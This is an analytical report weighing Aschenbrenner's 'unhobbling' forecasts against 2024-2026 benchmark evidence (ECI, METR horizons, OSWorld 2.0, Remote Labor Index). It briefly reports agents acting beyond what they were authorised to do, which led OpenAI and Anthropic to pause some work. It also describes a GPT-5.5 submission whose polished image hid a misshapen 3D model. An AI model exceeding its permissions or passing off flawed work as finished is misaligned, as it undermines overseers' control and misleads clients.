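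Post-training had therefore become an alternative to a bigger pretraining run. This is evidence against the claim that developers now get their gains from "a small amount of RL". However, post-training includes more than reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again.

The share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning is uncertain because developers publish too little about it. Even a large share would not prove that the resulting abilities were new. Ord's analysis of o1 suggests that reinforcement learning may be an inefficient way to raise scores, so a developer could use a lot of compute just to make a latent ability more reliable.

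Looking at which abilities improved is more revealing. DeepSeek's results are mixed, but if a single short course of training had removed a general limit on reasoning, we would expect gains on almost every kind of difficult work. The table compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built from the same base.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% |
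| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% |

The ability to solve contest problems hardly carried over to fixing bugs in real software. R1-Zero scored very low on editing code, perhaps partly because it had not been trained as an assistant and so had difficulty following formatting instructions. But even the finished R1 model, which had that training, reached only 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that checking a solution to a software problem takes a long time, so DeepSeek had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on such problems.

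Software engineering has since become a main target of training, and scores have risen sharply. Developers have needed many practice tasks. In January 2026, Epoch AI published interviews with 18 people from AI companies and start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. This industry supplies practice for one kind of work after another, which looks more like teaching than like removing a single obstacle. Even so, a model may learn each kind of work quickly because pretraining has already given it most of the component skills.

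### What could a GPT-4-class base model do today?

To test Aschenbrenner's claim cleanly, researchers would need to run the original GPT-4 in newer scaffolds and also give its 2023 base model the best post-training of 2026, with no newer pretraining data. They would vary the amount of reinforcement learning to see how much it takes to bring the model close to current ones.

Outside researchers can't easily do this, because they don't have GPT-4's weights. METR's series of agent tests on a single GPT-4 base model comes closest, but it ended in 2024, before reasoning models. It therefore gives a minimum for what the base model could do, but provides little evidence of what today's methods would get out of it.

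DeepSeek-V3-Base is a reasonable substitute in one respect, since DeepSeek built V3 to rival GPT-4. But its pretraining data was collected from the web later than GPT-4's. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the data included a lot of mathematics and code, which exposed the model to many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose. A base model trained on such pages may have learned ways of reasoning that GPT-4's base model lacked. If so, R1-Zero's training could have drawn on abilities that were latent in DeepSeek's model in December 2024 but not in OpenAI's in 2023.

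This problem has grown because some developers now teach reasoning before post-training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model whose training included a reasoning stage. It also notes that base models from Qwen and NVIDIA can solve difficult problems without examples in the prompt, though only in some of their attempts. If such a model needs little reinforcement learning, that may be because its developers have already taught it some reasoning. Experiments on 2026 base models therefore can't show how much ability was latent in GPT-4.

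For short problems with checkable answers, unhobbling can reasonably be described as removing constraints on existing models. The base models could already find many of the solutions, and a little training or better sampling brought them out. The description fits long projects much less well, because training has to combine simpler skills the model already has into a new one, and sometimes has to teach missing skills too.

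If the abilities were latent, removing the constraint takes little compute, but the gain stops at the limits of the base model, and further progress needs better pretraining. If reinforcement learning created them, gains can continue for longer, but each one requires more training compute. Aschenbrenner counts growth in training compute as a separate driver of progress. If part of that growth now goes to reinforcement learning, a forecast that adds the full growth in compute to the full gain from unhobbling counts some of the same progress twice.

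## Did capability jump, or climb faster?

Researchers can avoid the double counting by measuring total progress without dividing it among its causes. Aschenbrenner describes the gains from unhobbling as "step-changes", so one might expect a chart of AI capability to rise suddenly each time developers removed a limit.

A jump and a faster climb lead to different forecasts. Suppose models gain 8 points a year on some scale. A jump of 8 points puts them one year ahead of that trend, and they stay one year ahead if the old pace then resumes. If the pace doubles instead, they are one year ahead after one year and three years ahead after three years.

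### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track many years of progress, because early models score close to zero on it or later ones score close to 100%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one number.

An index like this has to account for the difficulty of each test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a comparable index built from mathematics questions alone. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, *b*. The model's predicted chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

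With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, the next to 88% and the next to 95%. So a model's percentage score levels off near the top of a test, even if its ability keeps rising at the same rate.

The ECI's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, 8 points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

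Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks at the highest score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 models set a record in that time. The researchers fitted two straight lines to those records and required the lines to meet.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6–11 |
| Pace after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13–18 |
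| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3–3.1 times |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines fitted better than one in 80–90% of the resampled datasets, depending on the size of the penalty for extra complexity. An acceleration is therefore likely, but uncertain because there are only 17 data points.

The whole interval for the bend falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Progress may have sped up before reasoning models existed, but a jump in scores in late 2024 could also produce this early bend. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a jump, so the best fit would start climbing earlier to make up for it.

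One doubtful score may also have moved the bend. The table behind this analysis puts Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, five points above the April version of GPT-4 Turbo. In Epoch AI's 2026 table, the May version of Gemini scores 127.1. Google released two versions of the model, but the older table has a single entry for it, and that entry may combine the later version's score with the earlier version's date.

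### How big a step was o1?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies sudden technological progress, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate happened at once. The same method works on the ECI.

In Epoch AI's 2026 table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130.0 in June 2024 and o1 is at 142.7 in December, a gain of 12.7 points in six months. At the earlier pace of 8 points a year, that gain would have taken about 1.6 years, so the field ended 2024 a little over a year ahead of its old schedule. The index's error ranges don't overlap (127.3 to 137.5 for Claude and 140.1 to 147.9 for o1), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

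The gain came in two steps, however. In September, o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview, set a record of 136.6. The full o1 then added 6.2 points. Each step equaled about 0.8 years of earlier progress.

GPT-4 may have been a bigger step than either. In the older table, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later, a gain of 7.2 points. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, and GPT-3.5's is very uncertain. Still, GPT-4 came from a much larger pretraining run than its predecessors, so unhobbling isn't the only source of steps. If a developer releases a new flagship only once a year, its scores will also rise in steps, even if its research advances smoothly.

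Releases have since become much more frequent. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on the ECI had changed 17 times since February 2024, with each lead lasting a median of about seven weeks. o1 led for just over three months, the second-longest lead after GPT-4's. Most of the recent increases in the top score were small, but two in late 2024 were larger.

### METR's time horizons

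METR's measure shows much less of a step in late 2024. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success on a task to how long the task takes skilled people, then finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks are mostly in software and research.

According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The table below converts gains on both measures into months of progress at the earlier pace, using 8 points a year for the ECI and one doubling every seven months for METR. The horizons come from METR's older set of tasks.

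| From one model to the next | Time between releases | Progress on the ECI | Progress on METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview | 3 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| o1-preview to o1 | 3 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| o1 to o3 | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |

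From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, models made 30 months' worth of progress on the ECI and 20 months' worth on METR's horizon in about 14 months. Progress sped up on both measures, but it was fastest at different points. On the ECI, it was fastest when the first reasoning models arrived. On METR's tasks, o1-preview, one of those models, had a horizon of 22 minutes, compared with 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training. That gap means little, since METR (2026) warns against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A month after o1-preview, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes.

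A likely explanation is that longer reasoning helped immediately with the self-contained questions in most benchmarks, while developers needed more time to train models for long tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new set, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI had estimated a much smaller acceleration from the older tasks, with the trend speeding up by 40% in October 2024.

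Part of the difference comes from the change of tasks. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes on the old set to 3.5 on the new one, while GPT-5's rose from 137 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon is therefore 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the old set and 61 times as long on the new one. Between the two models' releases, the horizon doubled about every six months by the old measurement and about every five by the new one.

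METR corrected its analysis in March 2026, lowering its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. This has little effect on the trend. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double about 8.2 times in two years. Cutting the final value by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

The human working times are a bigger source of error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in them could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Cutting only the newest model's horizon by 60% would lengthen the doubling time to about 106 days. The trend since 2024 would still be much faster than the one since 2019, but the estimated horizon for any single model could be far off.

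By 2026, the best models had also reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Globaia, a secondary source, gives the latest reading as roughly 17 hours, in April 2026. METR's series therefore can't show whether progress sped up again after that.

### Both, at least in mathematics and programming

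*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* allows for a jump in capability as well as a change in how fast it improves. The researchers tried eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. They fitted each curve to the earlier data and tested how well it predicted scores over the next six months, then added a new data point and repeated the test.

Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast, so Epoch AI finds both a one-off jump and a faster climb. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the split is not certain.

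A few scores from the 2026 table show the same pattern. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model without this kind of reasoning, came out in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. It scored 137.6, a gain of 11.8 points, or about 6 points a year. From o1-preview to GPT-5.5 Pro, a reasoning model from April 2026, scores rose about 16 points a year.

The faster pace also continued after o1's release. The record rose from 142.7 to 161.3 over the next 16 months, or about 14 points a year. If o1 had produced only a one-time jump, the pace should have fallen back to 8 points a year.

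A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted its results best. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers had not trained models for this setting, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration reliably.

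The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, the main targets of reinforcement learning, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. METR found that its own measure also varies by type of task, with time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks.

### Which driver sped up?

In the few months when reasoning models arrived, developers also used more reinforcement learning, gave models more compute for each answer and trained them to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes.

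A larger pretraining run is a poor explanation for the performance of the leading OpenAI models. GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5 with roughly a sixth of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates (6.6 × 10²⁵ operations against 3.8 × 10²⁶). The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about six for the two models to have used equal compute.

Two models from xAI come closer to isolating the effect of post-training. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 probably shares its pretraining with Grok 3 and that xAI added far more reinforcement learning. Grok 4 scored 147.1, compared with 139.1 for Grok 3. If Epoch AI is right about how xAI built them, post-training and longer reasoning added about a year of progress at the old pace. By the same estimates, the gain took about 40% more total training compute.

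Better data is another possible explanation. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho estimates the rate of all software progress, with a best guess of 10x a year and an 80% range of 2–50x. At 10x a year, efficiency would have risen a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he finds it hard to see how changes in model design could explain that. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text generated by other models.

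*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which Ho also discusses, traces most of an estimated 20,000-fold gain to the replacement of LSTMs by Transformers and to a better balance between model size and data. Both changes came before 2024, and both help more as training runs grow. The estimate extrapolates from training runs of at most 10¹⁸ operations to runs of 10²³, so the total is very uncertain. But if these two changes account for most of the gain, a sudden supply of new pretraining algorithms is unlikely to explain the faster pace after 2024.

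*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives an even lower estimate for algorithms. Its author, who has no experience training language models, thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, total less than 10x, or about 30% a year. That is about 0.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a fifth of the rate Aschenbrenner uses.

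The essay's example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The author suggests the 600-fold saving might break down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from tuning the software to the hardware and 8x from better data. These numbers are guesses that fit the total, but they show how a large gain in efficiency could come mostly from sources other than learning algorithms. The author leaves out RLHF, reasoning and tools because they can't sensibly be expressed as efficiency gains.

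The categories also overlap. Ho counts spending on reinforcement learning environments as spending on data, but Aschenbrenner would probably count an agent trained in those environments as unhobbled. The share of progress attributed to unhobbling therefore depends partly on which label one uses.

AI systems may now be speeding up AI research. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The assessment used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and METR said the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

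### Delisle's estimate for unhobbling

Delisle is one of the few people to put a yearly number on unhobbling. His June 2025 audit estimates 0.56 OOMs a year, or a factor of 3.6, with a range of 0.2–0.9 OOMs. He compares this with half an OOM a year, a rate he attributes to Aschenbrenner, but chapter I of Situational Awareness contains no such rate.

Delisle surveyed techniques from June 2024 to May 2025. He credits new training methods with a gain of 2–5x on the tasks they suit, and scaffolds, tools and similar aids with another 1–3x. Multiplied together, these give 2–15x, or 0.3–1.2 OOMs, with a midpoint of about 0.7. His estimate of 0.56 is lower, perhaps because he allows for failures and overlap, but he doesn't show the calculation.

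Some of the gains he multiplies together aren't measured in compute. For example, he counts the rise in R1-Zero's score on a mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0% as a 4.5-fold gain, which is the ratio of the two scores. If the base model had started at 50%, even a perfect score would have counted as only a twofold gain. Another of his figures measures how many human examples a technique saves. He calls the product "quite an imprecise figure" and his way of combining the gains unrigorous.

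His number might seem to explain much of the acceleration. Suppose that compute and algorithms together add 1 OOM a year, as Aschenbrenner assumes, and that this produced the earlier pace of 8.3 ECI points a year. A pace of 15.5 points a year would then require about 1.85 OOMs a year, and unhobbling at 0.56 would account for about two-thirds of the extra 0.85.

But that assumes unhobbling contributed nothing before 2024, although developers had already introduced RLHF and chain of thought by then. If it added half an OOM a year both before and after 2024, it explains almost none of the acceleration, however much it adds to the total. Unhobbling can explain a faster pace only if it sped up too, and Delisle has no estimate of its earlier rate to compare with.

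His range is also too wide to show how unhobbling compares with the other drivers. Over the four years of Aschenbrenner's forecast, 0.2 OOMs a year adds up to a factor of about 6, and 0.9 OOMs a year to a factor of about 4,000.

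## How close are agents to the predicted remote coworker?

Situational Awareness makes five forecasts about unhobbled systems that are specific enough to check. Checking them helps show how close agents are to the job Aschenbrenner described, which a faster pace of progress doesn't show.

| Forecast | Wording | Date | Verdict in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | models will "use a computer like a human would" | "soon" | Met for tasks of a few minutes, but not for most tasks of an hour or more |
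| Long projects | an agent that "can work on a problem independently for weeks" | by 2027 | Not met |
| Remote work | "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker" | by 2027 | Not met, though agents complete a growing minority of freelance projects |
| AI research | models able to "do the work of an AI researcher/engineer" | by 2027 | Close for much of the engineering, not for the research |
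| Economic effect | a jump in value that "could be somewhat discontinuous" | when the remote worker arrives | Too early to judge |

The essay projects progress through the end of 2027, so the deadline has not passed, and "not met" means not met yet.

### Can agents use a computer like a person?

Agents can complete most short computer tasks. In the original OSWorld benchmark, agents use ordinary desktop programs to do tasks that take a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a corrected version.

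*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests whether this ability extends to longer work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours and involve desktop software and 31 simulated websites for things like email, banking and team chat.

In one task, the agent has to submit an expenses claim. It must read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank transactions and recover a missing employee detail from an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent is supposed to notice and ask the user.

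Tasks in the benchmark have about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that the benchmark reports both full completion, the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and partial credit, the average share of checkpoints it passes. In June 2026, the best agent, Opus 4.8, scored 20.6% on full completion and 54.8% on partial credit, so it earned an average of about 43% of the credit on tasks it did not fully complete.

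Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% for the company's new model. This is a partial-credit score, so the nearest equivalent is 54.8%, and comparing it with 20.6% would exaggerate the improvement.

Even those two numbers come from different tests. OpenAI used the August release of the benchmark and ran only the 82 tasks that work offline. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, the August release changed both the tasks and the grading.

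OpenAI's announcement gives no full-completion score for Astra. The closest comparison is Claude Opus 5, which earned 70.2% partial credit on the same 82 tasks. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 5 finished 34.7% of them. Astra may have finished a similar share, but its partial credit isn't enough to safely infer this. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned almost the same partial credit (49.5% and 48.9%) but finished 13.0% and 18.2% of the tasks, respectively.

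Snorkel AI, which helped with the benchmark, lists Opus 5 twice on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, both times at the maximum effort setting. The full-completion scores are 44.3% and 31.4%, with no explanation for the difference. The best agents therefore seem to finish roughly a third to a half of the tasks, compared with a fifth in June.

Full completion matters more for the forecast than partial completion, because an employer can't do much with a half-finished expenses claim. It is also expensive, since Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in the June tests, or about $350 per completed task once failures are included.

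XLANG Lab found that the agents forgot constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They rarely failed because they couldn't click a button or write code. No model spent more than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and fixing them. None of the models compared by task length finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

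Agents don't always use a computer the way Aschenbrenner pictured, either. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software, largely avoiding the screen. Working this way is often faster, but GPT-5.5 did worse when important information appeared only on the screen.

Practice in the same software helps agents a little. Zhu and colleagues built a system in which one agent sets practice tasks, another attempts them and a third checks the results. The system saves lessons in a memory it can use during the test. With two open models, practice raised the number of fully completed OSWorld 2.0 tasks from 31 to 35 out of 82. On part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, it raised the number from 33 to 34 out of 67.

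This looks like a small version of onboarding, but the model that set the practice tasks had access to the real task. A new employee, by contrast, spends the first month learning things that will help with assignments nobody has written yet.

### Would a client accept the work?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on whole freelance projects. They bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers who had already completed them and collected the rest from other sources. Each project includes the brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. The projects range from architecture and product design to animation and data analysis. A typical one took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

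Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these newer results:

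| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The same organisation's newsletter, *AISN #76*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5. The two figures may count different sets of projects, since 38 of 240 is 15.8% and 37 of the 230 that the Center keeps private is 16.1%. Fable 5 dates from June 2026, before Opus 5 and Astra.

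The last three models in the table also had a better set-up than earlier ones. They ran in Claude Code or Codex with a tool for operating a desktop, more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better scaffolds, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the models, though Fable 5 had three times the budget and its tokens cost more.

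That budget was $150 per project, not far below the typical freelancer's price. If Fable 5 had spent all of it every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, including the money spent on failures. The actual figure is lower because many projects finished under budget. But a company that can't predict which projects will succeed has to pay for the failures and for someone to find them.

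Finding the failures is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, tuned it on older models and then tested it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, but an evaluator could discover that only by opening the file.

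Models look much better on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that tests writing, web research, administration and other tasks common to many professions. Human raters compare the model's answer with a professional's. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, raters preferred Claude Opus 4.1's answer 47% of the time in 2025. *A Two-Year Scorecard*, a June 2026 review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, cites a score of about 83% for GPT-5.4.

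Both benchmarks compare AI with professionals, but their tasks differ, which helps explain the gap in results. GDPval gives the model one self-contained task with detailed instructions. The Remote Labor Index requires a complete project, often with a 3D model, a video or a set of drawings that all have to agree with one another. An agent can do most steps of such a project well and still produce work no client would pay for.

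Neither benchmark directly tests whether an agent could work as a coworker. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both for Epoch AI in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that even high scores would not imply that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out any project that involves talking to people, so an agent that could complete every project as a contractor might still be a poor colleague if it never asked what the client really wanted.

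In other respects, the index may underrate agents. The freelancers were experienced, averaging more than 2,300 hours of paid work each, and many junior employees would fail to match them. The index also includes a lot of visual design and leaves out back-end programming, while Aschenbrenner's coworker spends some of its time submitting code.

Agents are also far from reliable on other tests of office work. Snorkel AI lists Astra as the leader on a set of 101 tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, with a score of 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. The same model scored twice as high in Codex, which supports the unhobbling argument, but it still failed about five out of six tasks there.

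Scores on such tests depend heavily on the version used. OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, Zhu and colleagues report 52.2% full completion on the 67 tasks they used, and Snorkel AI lists 34.2%.

### Can an agent work alone for weeks?

None of these benchmarks is made up of projects that take weeks, and METR's time horizon estimates become unreliable above 16 hours. The closest test of weeks-long work is a few of the freelance projects, which took a professional more than 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

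When the Center for AI Safety grouped those projects by how long a professional had needed, agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the work got longer. This seems to contradict OSWorld 2.0, where success fell towards zero on long tasks. One explanation is that the freelance projects cover very different kinds of work. A model can take minutes to produce digital art or code that would take a person hours, but it fails at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. In OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, longer tasks usually require keeping track of more facts across more programs.

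"Weeks" can therefore mean producing work that would take a person weeks, or staying on course through weeks of changing instructions, new information and earlier decisions. Agents may already do the first occasionally, in fields that suit them. The essay's phrase "the model-equivalent of a human going away for weeks" fits the first meaning, but the agent it describes also messages colleagues and finishes big projects, which requires the second. OSWorld 2.0 suggests that agents often lose track of the task within hours.

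An agent that works alone also has to stay within the limits set for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work on tool-using models in 2026 after agents did things they weren't authorised to do, according to Press Trust of India (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

### Can AI do the work of an AI researcher?

Aschenbrenner sets a high bar by forecasting a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". The strongest evidence that AI is approaching this bar comes from the AI companies themselves.

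In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. A model could easily overrate another model's contribution, as the AI judge overrated the freelance projects. Such overrating would affect the level of the index more than its trend, unless the rating model's errors also changed over the six months.

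In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a September 2026 article in Help Net Security, adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting 4–8 hours. A system that needs this much help can be very useful, but it can't yet do the job alone.

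OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, about three months after the end of 2027.

The only independent test here is much smaller. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

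The pattern in these two papers fits the companies' own descriptions, though two papers are too few to establish a success rate and newer models have come out since. Aschenbrenner treats "researcher/engineer" as one job, but agents have come much closer to doing the engineer's half. They can write the code and run the experiments, but they have had more trouble deciding which experiment is worth running and whether its result answers the question. Those judgments are also harder to train, because no software can check whether a research idea was good.

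### Has there been a "sonic boom"?

Aschenbrenner expected the economic value of AI to jump when the remote worker arrived, because companies would still be adapting to weaker systems and the remote worker would need almost no integration. Companies do seem to be adapting slowly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

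These figures can't confirm the jump, because the remote worker that is supposed to cause it doesn't exist yet. Slow gains so far fit the theory, but they would also fit if AI were an ordinary technology that takes decades to spread. Spending on AI has risen quickly without a remote worker. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Companies evidently pay a great deal for systems that still need integration, which leaves less value to arrive all at once later. A remote worker may also need integration. The agents in the freelance tests needed a prepared computer, a budget and a second agent to check their work, and a real company would have to add permissions, records and someone to take responsibility for mistakes.

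### What do the scorecards say?

Three reviews published in 2026 graded Aschenbrenner's forecasts more broadly. AI did much of the work on two of them, so their verdicts need checking.

An AI model produced most of the analysis in Jamie Harris's March 2026 evaluation. According to *A Two-Year Scorecard*, the evaluation found that models had met the essay's benchmark forecasts but that progress hadn't felt like the leap the essay described. The contrast between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supports this. Harris put AI revenue at $60 billion by the most generous count, well below the rate of about $100 billion that Aschenbrenner had sketched. The $60 billion figure is now out of date, since Anthropic's revenue alone has reportedly passed it.

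Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, looked at the evidence up to May 2026 and found that most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, while most of his political forecasts had not. Dubach counts test-time compute as a successful forecast because Aschenbrenner described reasoning models before any had come out.

That verdict is fair, but some of the details are wrong. Dubach says o1 appeared four months after the essay, but OpenAI released o1-preview after three. He also says Aschenbrenner got the idea of trading training compute for thinking time from research on AlphaGo, but the essay cites Jones's work on Hex for this and mentions AlphaGo when it discusses the shortage of training data. More importantly, the successes he lists concern a method, an exam and the supply of power and chips. A reader can accept all of them and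 still doubt that agents will be able to hold down a job.

*A Two-Year Scorecard* deals with the remote coworker more directly. It grades three forecasts as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Its author used Claude to help gather the evidence and estimates that AI wrote more than 30% of the text.

One of the three predictions the scorecard rates "on track" is that models would outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. That rating relies mainly on benchmark scores, including the 83% on GDPval. Under the scorecard's own criteria, it would change to "wrong" if, by the end of 2026, leading models could not complete most representative entry-level tasks without a person correcting their work. Agents finish under half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 and about a sixth of those in the Remote Labor Index, which makes "on track" look optimistic. These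 results don't settle the matter, because both benchmarks are harder than entry-level work.

The scorecard grades the forecast of AGI by 2027 as open because nobody had demonstrated an AI doing research alone from start to finish. The newer evidence supports that grade. However, the scorecard's test is much easier to meet than Aschenbrenner's. It will mark the forecast wrong only if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by January 2028, and it does not yet define "meaningful". Anthropic's 26%, if accurate, might already count, even though people lead or share most of the remaining work and the essay predicted a system that could do all the work.
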